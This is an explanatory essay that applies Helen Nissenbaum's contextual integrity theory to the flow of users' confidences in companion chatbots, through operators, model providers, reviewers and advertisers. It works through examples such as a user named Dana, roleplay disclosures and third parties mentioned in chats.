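# Contextual integrity as a test of privacy violations in companion chatbots

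## Companion chatbots and where their conversations go

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance, roleplay and confession. They tell them things they might otherwise tell a friend, write in a diary or keep to themselves, and a company keeps the record. Some companies ask new users for an identity document or a selfie, and many reserve the right to reuse old chats. Azam, Karim and Das (2026), in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, explain users' objections to both practices partly through Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the social setting in which a person shared it. Applying the theory requires knowing fairly exactly who receives what information, which depends on how the products work.

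### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product built around a lasting character and an ongoing relationship, unlike a task assistant, whose job is done once it has answered. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, writes that a session with an assistant closes, while developers design a companion to recall last week's talk, bring up subjects unprompted and never quite end the conversation. The appeal predates the technology. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions, and people confided in it despite its simplicity.

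Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a personal companion to name and shape. Luka's founder had earlier trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. Character.AI, created by two former Google researchers, instead offers a library of characters that users write and other users talk to. By May 2026, according to Rijo, it had more than eighteen million characters and over twenty million monthly users. Less famous services can also be large. Novi, a companion service that the UK communications regulator Ofcom began investigating over its age checks, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

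California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over many interactions. The definition excludes customer service bots, characters inside video games and standalone voice assistants. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law defines an "operator" as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Here, "operator" means the company that runs the chatbot and holds its records, which in practice is nearly always the operator under the law as well.

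New York's legislators chose a narrower test. Under the New York State Senate's published text, a system counts as an AI companion only if it retains information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones. It must also ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters.

General assistants such as ChatGPT are hard to classify under either law because their makers sell them for work and study. But many people talk to them as companions, and the two kinds of product have been growing more alike. Both now offer memory and personalisation, according to *Talking to machines*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A general assistant therefore counts here as a companion chatbot when someone uses it as one.

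### How many people use them

In August and September 2026, Ofcom surveyed 2,004 British children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. About eight in ten children had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 53% of child users had turned to a chatbot for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Over a third of child users opened one every day, and 64% of adults had used one, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

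The best official figure on companionship among adults is a little older and comes from Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), published in April. Ofcom surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over in autumn 2025. It found that 54% of adults used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and that 12% of those users did so "for conversational purposes", rising to 19% among users aged 25 to 34. Together, the 54% and 12% figures imply that about one adult in fifteen used AI for conversation. The same calculation for children who are online gives about one in fourteen.

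Other surveys have produced far higher numbers. The Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, found that some four in five young adults had used an AI companion, as Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* reports. Much of the gap probably comes from what each survey asked. The Autonomy Institute's count includes people who tried a character app once out of curiosity, while Ofcom's smaller figures cover people who named company or conversation as a reason for their use. Ofcom's approach can miss some companion use, because a teenager who asks a chatbot why a friend has gone quiet may think of this as getting advice and not tick the box for company.

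The companies' own logs could help establish how common parasocial use is, meaning use in which the user treats the software as a social partner. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, a 2025 study of companion platforms, recommends that the UK government's AI Security Institute ask the makers of general-purpose models what percentage of their usage is parasocial. There is more agreement about the trend. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that the Oxford researchers Florence Enock and Helen Margetts found British users increasingly turn to AI for personal support and companionship.

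### The path of a message

Suppose a nurse types to her companion chatbot at one in the morning: "My sister is drinking again and I can't face the ward tomorrow." Products differ, and some operators disclose more about their systems than others, so the route described below is the usual one for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, with the main variations noted.

Her phone stores the text and often a copy of the recent conversation, and anyone who can unlock the phone can read them. Many apps also contain other companies' software that counts taps, reports crashes or places advertisements. Those companies typically receive a device identifier and a list of events (the app opened at 00:58, the session lasted forty minutes) but not the words of the conversation, although what they receive depends on the operator's settings. Because the message is encrypted in transit, her phone company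 can see that she contacted the service, and when, but cannot read what she wrote.

That encryption ends at the operator's server. In a messenger such as Signal, only the phones at either end hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it carries. With a companion chatbot, the operator's server is the other end, and the model ordinarily needs readable text to compute a reply. The server links the nurse's message, the time and her internet address to her account, which may also hold an email address and payment details. Operators commonly rent their servers from a cloud company, whose staff may have some technical means of reaching the data, though contracts and access controls are meant to restrict this.

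The server then assembles a prompt, the full text that the language model will process. A language model does not by itself retain a conversation between requests, so the server has to supply the past each time. The prompt contains a description of the character, some stored notes about the user, the most recent part of the chat and the new message. The companion appears to remember because the server resends this material. As a result, the server can send weeks of earlier disclosures to the model along with a twelve-word message.

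Some operators run their own model. Others pay for access to one that another company hosts, so the bundle leaves the operator's systems. The model provider processes the bundle and may keep a copy for a time, for instance to check for abuse, under the terms of its contract with the operator. The bundle mentions her sister's drinking even if it leaves out the nurse's name.

A safety filter, often a smaller model that sorts text into categories, checks her message before the main model answers, the answer before she sees it, or both. The operator, the model provider or a specialist contractor may run it. The filter might classify her sentence as mild distress. A mention of suicide would score much higher, and could bring up a helpline number or place the conversation in a queue for a person to read. From July 2027, California requires operators to send its Office of Suicide Prevention an annual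 report summarizing some of what they learn about such cases. The report must not contain identifiers.

Within seconds, the reply reaches the nurse's phone, and the operator's database stores both her message and the reply. Routine backups soon copy them too. Besides this log, which is a word-for-word transcript, the operator may also keep a memory summary. The summary is a set of short notes that software extracts from the log, often by sending another request to a language model, for use in later prompts. From the nurse's one sentence, the software might produce "works in a hospital; sister has an alcohol problem; anxious about work". She wrote none of those phrases, and the second is an inference that could be wrong.

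The message may go no further, but employees or contractors may read it because the filter flagged the conversation, the user reported a fault, or the operator samples chats to grade the model's replies. The operator may also copy it into a training set, the text engineers use to adjust later versions of the model. That copy is separate from the log, as is anything the model retains from it. Azam and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Zhan and colleagues that the policies of romantic chatbots often grant broad permission for storage, analysis and model training. These policies show what operators allow themselves to do, but it is harder for outsiders to learn how often they do it.

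On a platform like Character.AI, the person who wrote the character is also involved. Azam and colleagues discuss interview research that includes creators, moderators and the platform among the parties to what looks like a relationship between two. Writing a character does not by itself give its creator access to other people's chats, so the creator may influence what a user discloses without ever seeing it.

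The remaining parties obtain the record only in unusual circumstances. A court or the police may compel the operator to hand it over, an intruder may steal it, or a buyer may acquire it with the business. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and its stored conversations may now be sold or licensed, as Phillips points out in *The Ticker Tape*.

### What people share, and how the record grows

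Azam and colleagues report that users tell romantic chatbots about their daily routines, grief, trauma, confessions, sexual content and fantasies. Their evidence is 2,909 posts about privacy from 79 Reddit discussion communities. These posts come from people already thinking about privacy, and they do not show how common each kind of disclosure is. Ofcom's long-running interviews with about twenty adults found more everyday examples. Some participants had asked an AI for advice on a break-up, or had kept it running for company while they worked from home.

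A poll by the price-comparison firm Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), found that 17% of Britons had told an AI something they had never told another person. Among people under 35, the figure was 35%. A company's publicity poll deserves less weight than Ofcom's surveys, but the reasons people gave are informative. A fifth said the chatbot was private and anonymous, and 14% said it would not gossip.

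Roleplay and information about third parties both complicate the record. In roleplay, a user may write as a murderer, a widow or a starship captain, sometimes in the first person and sometimes with details from real life mixed in, and the log does not mark which sentences are fiction. Software that summarizes such a log can record part of the plot as a fact about the user. Users also disclose information about people who are not in the conversation. Someone asking for advice on a break-up has to describe the other person, and the nurse's message contains more about her sister's health than about her own.

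A companion chatbot that started afresh each evening would be a poor companion, so the operator keeps past conversations and feeds them back into the software. The software also generates questions about the user's day and feelings, and the answers add to the record. Rijo adds that operators have a commercial reason to encourage this, because they measure success by the depth and duration of the relationship. Someone who sends forty messages a day will have written more than seven thousand in six months. Few of these messages would interest a stranger, but together they reveal the user's working hours, places, illnesses, quarrels and the names of relatives.

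Such a log can identify its author even if the operator strips out her name, email address and device number, because each detail she mentions rules out most of the people who might have written it. If *N* people could be the author, and shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of them fit three details, then about *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ fit all three, provided the details are independent. If the nurse's city has 200,000 adults and one in seventy is a nurse, her profession narrows the candidates to about 2,900. A dated message complaining about working on her birthday narrows them to the eight or so who share that birthday. If one nurse in ten works with children, a mention of the children's ward will probably leave only her.

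The true numbers would differ because real details overlap, and a reader would still need an outside source, such as a hospital's staff page or a social media profile, to name the remaining person. But this example used only four details, and six months of conversation supply hundreds. Once someone has identified the nurse, they can find her sister with little more work, even though the sister may never have opened the app.

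## Contextual integrity: five parameters and two stages of judgment

A message to a companion chatbot can reach the operator, a model provider, a human reviewer and perhaps, years later, whoever buys the business. Contextual integrity is a theory for judging which of these parties should have the message. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, has worked on it since the late 1990s, and the current version differs in several respects from the first she published.

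### From privacy in public to informational norms

The theory grew out of the problem of "privacy in public". Shops were issuing loyalty cards, cities were putting up cameras, and databases made it easy to combine the records. Many people felt that this invaded their privacy, but the leading accounts of privacy gave little support to that view, since anyone nearby could have seen the same purchases and journeys. Nissenbaum (2016), in *At the Intersection of Ethics and Technology*, dates her work on the problem to 1997 and her solution to 2004.

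Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that anyone who gathers or spreads information must respect the norms of the context it comes from. She built on *Spheres of Justice* by the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that goods such as money, medical care and public office belong to separate spheres of life, each with its own principle for distributing them. People may fairly use money to buy a car, but someone who buys a court's verdict is using money in a sphere where it should have no influence. Walzer called this kind of domination tyranny. Nissenbaum applied the same idea to information, which is why her article describes public surveillance as injustice and "even tyranny".

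The 2004 article describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal, or ask others to reveal, in a given setting. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards. Friendship shows why both are needed. Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that friends may tell each other almost anything, including their political opinions and sexual history, but a friend who hears these things may not pass them to a third person. Breaching either kind of norm violates contextual integrity.

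Nissenbaum (2007) credits the philosophers James Rachels and Ferdinand Schoeman with earlier versions of the idea, and cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as existing examples. Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, combined the two kinds of norm into a single informational norm, which describes a whole flow at once. *Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, quotes the book's account of the right to privacy as a right to "appropriate flow of personal information" rather than a right to secrecy or control.

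"Context" also needed a definition, particularly after the Obama White House included "respect for context" in a proposed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012. Privacy advocates and technology companies, who usually disagree, both welcomed the proposal. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) suspected that they agreed only because each side read the phrase differently. "Context" could mean a technical platform, an industry, a business model or a social domain such as healthcare or education. If it meant a business model, a company would in effect set its own standard, because any information flow that served its plans would respect the context. Nissenbaum therefore argues that a context should be understood as a social domain, with roles, activities, norms and purposes that do not depend on one firm's plans. Under this definition, an operator cannot show that a use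 of intimate chats is appropriate just by pointing out that companion apps make money that way.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, concedes that she had previously put too little stress on a context's purposes, and she now treats its aims and values as its "very essence". Healthcare, for example, is defined by people's efforts to cure disease and relieve pain, not by the hospital buildings where this often happens.

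### The five parameters

Suppose Dana, who talks to a companion character most evenings, tells it that she has stopped taking her antidepressants. Five parameters describe this information flow.

| Parameter | What it describes | Dana's message |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person the information is about | Dana |
| Sender | The party that passes the information | Dana |
| Recipient | The party that gets it | The companion character, as a confidant |
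| Information type | The kind of information | Use of psychiatric medication |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it passes | In confidence |

In 2015 Nissenbaum counted the same five parameters as three, because she grouped the subject, sender and recipient as "actors". Dana's phone sends her words to the operator's server, but she addresses them to the character, so the table lists the character as the recipient for now.

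The three actors are described by role, such as patient, friend or employer, and one person can hold several roles. Malkin (2023), in an introduction to the theory for security engineers, gives the example of a doctor who is also a friend. People expect different things of that person depending on whether they mention a symptom in the surgery or at a family party. The subject and sender may also be different people. If Dana had written that her brother had stopped taking his pills, he would be the subject of a flow he knew nothing about.

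Information types also come from the context. Medicine has symptoms, diagnoses and prescriptions, while education has grades and test scores. Nissenbaum prefers these types to broad labels such as "sensitive" or "public" because people share supposedly sensitive facts with the right recipient without hesitation.

The transmission principle, the least familiar of the five parameters, sets the terms on which information may pass from one party to another. Nissenbaum compares it to a sluice gate. Information may pass in confidence, with the subject's consent, with notice, under a warrant, by sale, or on the understanding that each party will tell the other something in return. A camera in a public square changes the transmission principle even if, as its defenders say, passers-by could see the same people anyway. People in a square can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see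 who is watching through the camera.

A norm that omits a parameter is ambiguous. "Dana may reveal in confidence that she has stopped her medication" has no recipient, so it covers telling either her psychiatrist or her employer. "The operator may give Dana's message to the police" has no transmission principle, so it could mean giving it to them under a warrant or as a favour. "Dana may tell a friend in confidence about a change of medication" has no subject, so it covers her own medication and, if she is a pharmacist, a customer's. "Dana's friend may tell her sister what Dana said" has no information type, so it covers both Dana's antidepressants and her request for a lift. "An advertiser may learn about Dana's medication with her consent" has no sender, so it covers both Dana filling in a survey and her pharmacy handing over its records.

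Nissenbaum reports some evidence that people notice these gaps. She and Kirsten Martin ran two large vignette studies, surveys that change the details of a short scenario between versions. Respondents paid attention to all five parameters, and when a description left some out, different people interpreted it differently. People asked in a poll whether chatbots may "share health data" are therefore likely to be answering different questions. Close analysis of American privacy rules for health and financial records also turned up all five parameters. People can leave a parameter unstated when the setting makes it obvious, as when everyone using a hospital's system knows that the subject is the patient.

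How the recipient uses the information may be a sixth parameter. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add it, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". Her reason was company takeovers. Law or contract may forbid one firm to send its records to another, but if the second firm buys the first, it gets the records anyway. Malkin suggests handling use through roles instead. An operator that reads Dana's message to compose a reply is acting as the provider of her companion. If it reads the same message to choose an advertisement, it is acting as an advertiser, which changes the recipient parameter even though the text has not left the server. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum 2025), an article mainly about inference, lists the purposes of use among the things the theory evaluates. Some such addition is hard to avoid for companion chatbots, since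 much reuse happens inside a single company.

### The rule as a formula

Nissenbaum and three computer scientists turned part of the theory into logic, so that software could check whether a system obeys a set of privacy norms. In Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, norms are either positive or negative. A positive norm describes a flow that the context allows. A negative norm sets a condition that every flow of a certain kind must meet. If *P* is the set of positive norms in a context and *N* the set of negative ones, the rule for a flow *f* is:

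appropriate(*f*) ⇔ (∃ *p* ∈ *P* : *f* satisfies *p*) ∧ (∀ *n* ∈ *N* : *f* complies with *n*)

A flow is appropriate if at least one positive norm permits it and it breaks none of the negative norms.

Suppose a clinic has one norm of each kind. The positive norm allows it to send patients their own health information. Under the negative norm, which Nissenbaum gives as an example from the American health privacy law HIPAA, a patient may receive psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's prior approval. If the clinic sends Dana her blood test results, it follows the positive norm and doesn't violate the negative one. If it sends her the therapy notes before the psychiatrist has approved, the positive norm still allows the flow, but the flow is inappropriate because it violates the negative norm.

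The word "prior" matters here because whether a flow is appropriate can depend on what happened earlier or what must happen later. Barth and colleagues therefore used temporal logic, which can express the order of events. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* summarizes a rule from American financial law under which a bank that shares certain customer information with an unaffiliated company must notify the customer, either before or after sharing it. A bank that shares first must still notify the customer, so whether it complied depends on what it does later.

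This works well for hospitals and banks, which have written rules. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that the model assumes explicit norms, well-known contexts and a definite role for each participant, and that social networks have none of these. Companion chatbots largely lack them too.

The formula also prohibits any flow that no positive norm covers, however harmless it may be. Nissenbaum's 2019 article is more lenient and counts a flow as appropriate if it at least does not contravene the norms, so it would allow a truly new kind of flow that the formula would prohibit. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a more recent reference guide, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call such a case a "lacuna", or gap, and require further evaluation. This seems the most sensible of the three approaches for companion chatbots, which produce many flows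 that nobody had to consider before.

### Comparing and evaluating

The guide describes a procedure with two main stages. In the comparison stage, the analyst identifies the context, describes the flow using the five parameters, finds the established norms and checks whether the flow fits them. If it does, the analysis ends. If the flow departs from a norm, it is a prima facie violation, meaning it counts as a violation unless somebody can justify it. Prima facie violations and gaps in the norms go on to the evaluation stage.

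To identify the norms, an analyst has to find out what people actually expect. Malkin stresses that one person's opinion, however reasonable, cannot be a norm if everyone else disagrees. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, notes that social norms are always changing and that an analysis captures them at one moment.

It is natural to compare a new technology with the closest existing setting. When courts began putting their records online, Nissenbaum's approach was to compare the five parameters of the old and new flows. The documents and the people they described were the same, but a paper file reached only those who went to the courthouse and asked for it, while an online file is available to anyone who types in a name. This comparison refutes the claim, made by defenders of the practice, that nothing had changed because the records were already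 public. It does not prove that putting records online is wrong.

Nissenbaum says that audiences have shown her countless practices with no reasonable precursor to compare them with, and she no longer thinks the analyst must find one first. It may be enough to map the new flow carefully and go straight to evaluating it.

The evaluation has three layers. The analyst first considers the interests of everyone the flow affects, including what they gain, what they risk, and whether some acquire power over others. The analyst then considers general moral and political values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech. Finally, the analyst asks whether the flow helps or hinders the purposes of its context. Nissenbaum regards this last layer as missing from most privacy debates.

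Medical confidentiality shows what this last layer adds. Patients want to keep their records from employers, and employers want to hire healthy staff. Weighing only these two interests might not settle who should see the records. But patients who expect their employers to see their records may lie to their doctors or avoid them altogether, and if they have an infectious disease, other people will catch it. So confidentiality serves the purpose of medicine as well as the patient. The same purpose can justify disclosure without the patient's consent, as when a doctor reports an infection to public health officials without asking the patient.

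Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt throughout because she presumes they represent a compromise a society has reached among competing interests. She acknowledges the objection that a norm may have lasted only because it suits the powerful, and hopes the evaluation will expose such cases. The theory does not specify how much weight each layer should have, and Malkin accepts that the resulting judgments are subjective and open to dispute.

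### Dana and the advertiser

Now change one parameter of Dana's message. An advertising company has placed its software inside the companion app, and the operator has set it up so that it also receives what she types. Dana is still the sender and the subject, and the information still concerns her medication. Suppose too that the advertising company keeps what it learns strictly to itself and uses it only to decide which advertisements to show her. Only the recipient is different. (If the operator had sold her message instead, the sender and the transmission principle would have changed as well.)

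Dana's conversation resembles both friendship and healthcare, since she is confiding in something she treats as a friend and discussing medical treatment. Under the friendship norm in Nissenbaum's 2016 slides, one may not share a friend's confidences, "except, perhaps, with one's spouse", which rules out an advertiser listening in. For healthcare, her 2019 article lists advertisers among those from whom medical staff should keep patient information. Neither setting has a norm that would permit the flow, so it is a prima facie violation under either comparison. This is true however discreet the advertiser is, because the norms exclude the advertiser from hearing the confidence at all.

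In the evaluation, some interests favour the flow. The advertiser reaches a likely customer, the operator earns money that may keep the app free, and Dana might see an advertisement for a therapist she ends up liking. But a company now knows that she may be unwell and can time its offers accordingly, and she is unaware of this. She could also see an advertisement for an unproven remedy when she is most likely to buy it. The arrangement also conflicts with general values. It unfairly takes advantage of people in proportion to their distress, and it threatens their autonomy by influencing their decisions without their knowledge.

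The purpose of the context probably decides the matter. People confide to say things they find hard to say elsewhere. If Dana learned that advertisers received her messages, she would have good reason to leave out the antidepressants, and users like her would lose much of what they came for. The operator could also fund the app with subscriptions, or with advertisements not based on what users write, so the app's benefits do not depend on this flow. The prima facie violation therefore stands.

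Changing the recipient can make a disclosure easier to justify in the evaluation stage even if it still violates the norms in the comparison stage. If Dana's message went to her doctor, it would still depart from the norms of friendship, because people do not expect a friend to call their doctor without their knowledge. But stopping antidepressants suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and her doctor could help. However, the disclosure could also interfere with her right to make her own decisions about treatment, and she would probably never confide in the app again. The answer would depend on further facts, above all how much danger she was in. According to Malkin, therapists work under a similar norm and keep a patient's state of mind to themselves unless they believe the patient is in danger.

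### Secrecy, control and co-ownership

Older theories of privacy would describe Dana's case differently. One family treats privacy as secrecy or limited access. Shmatikov quotes the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, who defined privacy as "a limitation of others' access to an individual". On this view, Dana gave up some privacy when she told her companion, and would give up more by telling her psychiatrist. Nissenbaum objects that this puts privacy in conflict with nearly every useful exchange, so people talk of trading it for convenience or public health. Under contextual integrity, a patient who tells her psychiatrist about her medication loses no privacy, because the flow is appropriate.

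Another family treats privacy as control. Shmatikov quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who called it "the control we have over information about ourselves". In practice, this view often becomes a rule of notice and consent, under which a company publishes its policy and the user clicks to accept. In contextual integrity, the subject's consent is one transmission principle among many. Some flows are appropriate without it. For example, people in the United States must report their income to the tax authority. In other cases, consent is not enough. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that even clearer privacy policies would fail, because notice and consent assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. When Dana accepted the app's terms, she may not yet have been taking antidepressants or thinking of stopping them.

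A defender of the control theory can fairly reply that a hurried click was never real control, which narrows the gap between the two theories. But the defender would then have to explain which consent counts and for which flows, and that explanation would have to draw on something besides the user's agreement. Contextual integrity draws on the norms of the setting.

Communication Privacy Management, which the communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed from 1991, is closer to contextual integrity. In this theory, people regard their private information as their own and use rules to decide whom to tell. Whoever hears it becomes a co-owner, and the co-owners have to agree on who else may know. When they fail to agree, or one of them breaks the agreement, the result is conflict, hurt feelings and a loss of trust, which Petronio calls boundary turbulence.

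In both theories, information keeps its restrictions after someone has shared it, but the restrictions come from different sources. Petronio's rules come largely from the people involved. If Dana tells a human friend about the antidepressants and asks her not to mention them to their running club, they have made a rule that isn't part of any wider norm, and Communication Privacy Management describes this well. Nissenbaum's norms usually exist before the conversation starts. Dana doesn't need to ask her friend to keep the information from advertisers, because both already know that friends don't pass such things on to them.

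The two theories also have different aims. Petronio set out to explain how people manage disclosure and what happens when it goes wrong. Her theory can predict that Dana will feel betrayed when she learns about the advertiser, but it gives no separate standard for deciding whether the advertiser should have had the message. Nissenbaum's evaluation stage is meant to supply one. It can also apply where no one negotiated the terms, as is usual when someone signs up for a companion app, because the operator has already written them.

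## The context: friendship, fiction, confession or commercial service

An advertiser that received Dana's message about her antidepressants would break the norms of both friendship and healthcare, so that case didn't require a choice between the two contexts. The choice matters if an employee of the operator reads the message to grade the companion's reply, when Dana hasn't reported a fault and nobody thinks she is in danger. Whether this violates her privacy depends on whether she was confiding in a friend, talking to a kind of therapist, writing in a diary or using a commercial service.

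Developers used to settle the context in advance. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers built each earlier system for a particular application, whereas a general-purpose chatbot may correct someone's grammar and then give them medical guidance. Companion conversations mix contexts even more closely. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as relevant to teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. One user described a chatbot as a therapist, friend, partner and listener all at once.

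### Four contexts and one employee

Friends and romantic partners are expected to keep each other's confidences. According to Roessler (2013), a person's friends and family differ from her neighbours, colleagues and employer partly in what they know about her. An employee who reads Dana's message learns what a friend would know about her without being her friend, so reading it is a prima facie violation.

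Therapy allows a little more sharing. Patients accept that a physician may consult a specialist, as Nissenbaum observed in 2011, and a therapist may discuss a difficult case with a supervisor. But Nissenbaum argues that patients sign consent forms they barely understand because they trust the system behind the forms, including its long training, state certification and professional codes. A chatbot operator that wanted the same freedom to consult colleagues would need comparable safeguards. Azam and colleagues say that users bring therapy-like vulnerability to companion chatbots, but that this does not make the chatbots therapy. Religious confession is stricter than therapy, since a Catholic priest may not repeat what he hears to anyone, even to prevent a crime.

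A diary normally has no recipient. Its writer decides whether to show anyone a page, just as a novelist decides whether to ask a friend to read a draft. Some users think of their chats this way. One user quoted by Azam and colleagues was angry that an operator might train its model on roleplay, which the user called "MY story". Under this norm, the employee who reads the chats is reading private papers, which is a prima facie violation even if they contain nothing embarrassing.

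The employee has much of a case for reading Dana's message only if the companion is a consumer service. Customers expect staff to see the information needed to supply the product and check that it works. American telephone law contains a close precedent, which Nissenbaum discussed in 2015. A phone company's staff may intercept calls when the service or the protection of the company's property requires it, but they may monitor calls at random only for mechanical or service quality checks. She calls this a "brilliant compromise" because looser access might discourage intimate or political conversations. However, an engineer can check a line for noise without paying attention to what the callers say, while an employee grading a companion has to read Dana's message to judge the reply. The precedent therefore supports limited checks better than routine reading.

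Commercial norms also limit what customers reveal. In Zimmer's example, a client tells a financial adviser about her investments but not her physical condition. A customer who told a shop assistant that she had stopped taking her antidepressants would be oversharing, yet operators design companion chatbots to invite such disclosures.

| Context | Norm | An employee reads Dana's message to grade the reply |
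|---|---|---|
| Friendship or romance | Whoever hears a confidence keeps it | Prima facie violation |
| Therapy or confession | A therapist may consult colleagues who owe the same confidentiality; a priest may tell nobody | Prima facie violation, unless therapy is the model and the employee owes that duty |
| Diary or private fiction | The writer decides who reads it | Prima facie violation |
| Consumer service | Staff may see what they need to run and check the service | Allowed if the check is limited and requires the real message |

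### What an invented scene reveals

So far Dana has written in her own voice, but much of what people write to chatbots is fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, 2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations involved stories, roleplay, fan fiction or erotica. Heavy users dominated, so the share of users who write fiction may be smaller. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young people on Character.AI often use a single chatbot character to play out scenes with a whole cast, writing dialogue in quotation marks and narration in italics.

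If Dana writes a scene in which a lighthouse keeper called Mara throws her pills into the sea, the operator's log records that Dana wrote it, when she wrote it and how often she returned to it. The scene is therefore information about Dana, even though Mara doesn't exist. It is best described as private imaginative work, and people already have norms for this type of information. They don't read someone's unfinished stories without asking. A story can seem to fall outside these norms because it may have no real subject. Nissenbaum discussed a related difficulty in 2019 with bare GPS coordinates, which escape informational norms because they appear to have no meaning.

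It is harder to say what the scene reveals about Dana's life. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which Roberta plays an ill-tempered queen. Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and enjoy herself, and the queen's intolerance is no evidence of her own. A scene is evidence about its author only if people with some trait write such scenes more often than people without it:

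odds after reading = odds before reading × P(scene | trait) / P(scene | no trait)

Suppose one user in ten has taken antidepressants, and these users write about discarded pills twice as often as everyone else. Dana's scene then raises the probability that she has taken them from 10% to about 18%. If the scene also names a drug and accurately describes the effects of stopping it, people who have taken antidepressants might be fifty times as likely as other users to write it, which would raise the probability to about 85%.

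By the same reasoning, playing out a popular plot reveals little about how a person behaves, because so many people do it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular Character.AI characters. Of these, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 22% involved violence or abuse, and 8% featured the mafia or other organised crime. Repetition reveals more, though mainly about taste. Gupta describes users who request variations on the same story over long periods. Their logs would show what they like to imagine, which they may want to keep private even if they would never want it to happen.

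### A disclosure inside a story

Some people use fiction to talk about real experiences. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' material found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it directly. A Reddit user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues acted out situations that had triggered mental health episodes, to practise handling them better.

A personal disclosure made through fiction should keep its real-world privacy norms. If a patient tells her doctor about "a friend" who has stopped taking her tablets, and both understand that she means herself, the doctor owes her the same confidentiality as if she had said "I". Someone reading a chat log, however, may not recognise that the user is talking about themselves.

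Suppose Dana writes the part of Mara, her companion chatbot plays Mara's sister, and Mara tells her sister that she stopped taking her tablets three weeks ago. An employee who reads this is reading Dana's unfinished story if she made the detail up, or a confidence about her health if it is true of her. Under the norms of private writing or friendship, reading it is a prima facie violation in both cases, so nobody has to work out whether the detail is true of Dana.

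The uncertainty matters more if the employee or the memory software records the plot as a fact about Dana, because the information is then about her instead of Mara. The record is false if Dana made the scene up, and if she didn't, the operator has removed the disguise she chose. The operator should therefore keep the scene as confidential as if it were true, but shouldn't record it as a fact about her.

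If the scene suggests that Dana may be in danger, the software can pause the story and ask her whether she is, much as Roberta might break character to sort out a problem with the game. Dana's answer may not always settle the matter. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' material sometimes had trouble telling whether a remembered event had happened in real life or in a chat.

### People who never joined the conversation

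Conversations about real life have the opposite problem, because they often involve people who never agreed to take part. One participant in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said they talked to a companion about, among other things, events in the lives of family and friends. Dana can't accept the operator's terms on her brother's behalf. Trask, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, note that contextual integrity, unlike approaches based on the user's consent, covers both users and non-users.

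Whether Dana may discuss her brother's illness also depends on the context. People ask close friends for advice about their relatives, and patients can hardly describe their lives to a therapist without mentioning other people. A diarist may write about anyone because nobody else receives the diary. No comparable norm allows a customer to give a consumer service her brother's medical history. Treating the chatbot as a consumer service therefore provides the strongest excuse for the employee's reading but the weakest for Dana's disclosure. An operator is inconsistent if it invites her to confide as she would in a friend, then relies on the norms of a consumer service to read what she wrote.

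Dana may tell a friend that her boyfriend left her, because the break-up is part of her own life, but it doesn't free her to repeat everything he told her in confidence. The evaluation stage can change this answer. Trask and colleagues observe that domestic abuse and addiction complicate information flows within families, and someone who needs advice about a violent partner has a strong reason to describe what he does. Children can rarely consent for themselves. Parents may properly discuss them with doctors, teachers and trusted friends when this helps with their care, but that doesn't give an operator's staff permission to read the same details.

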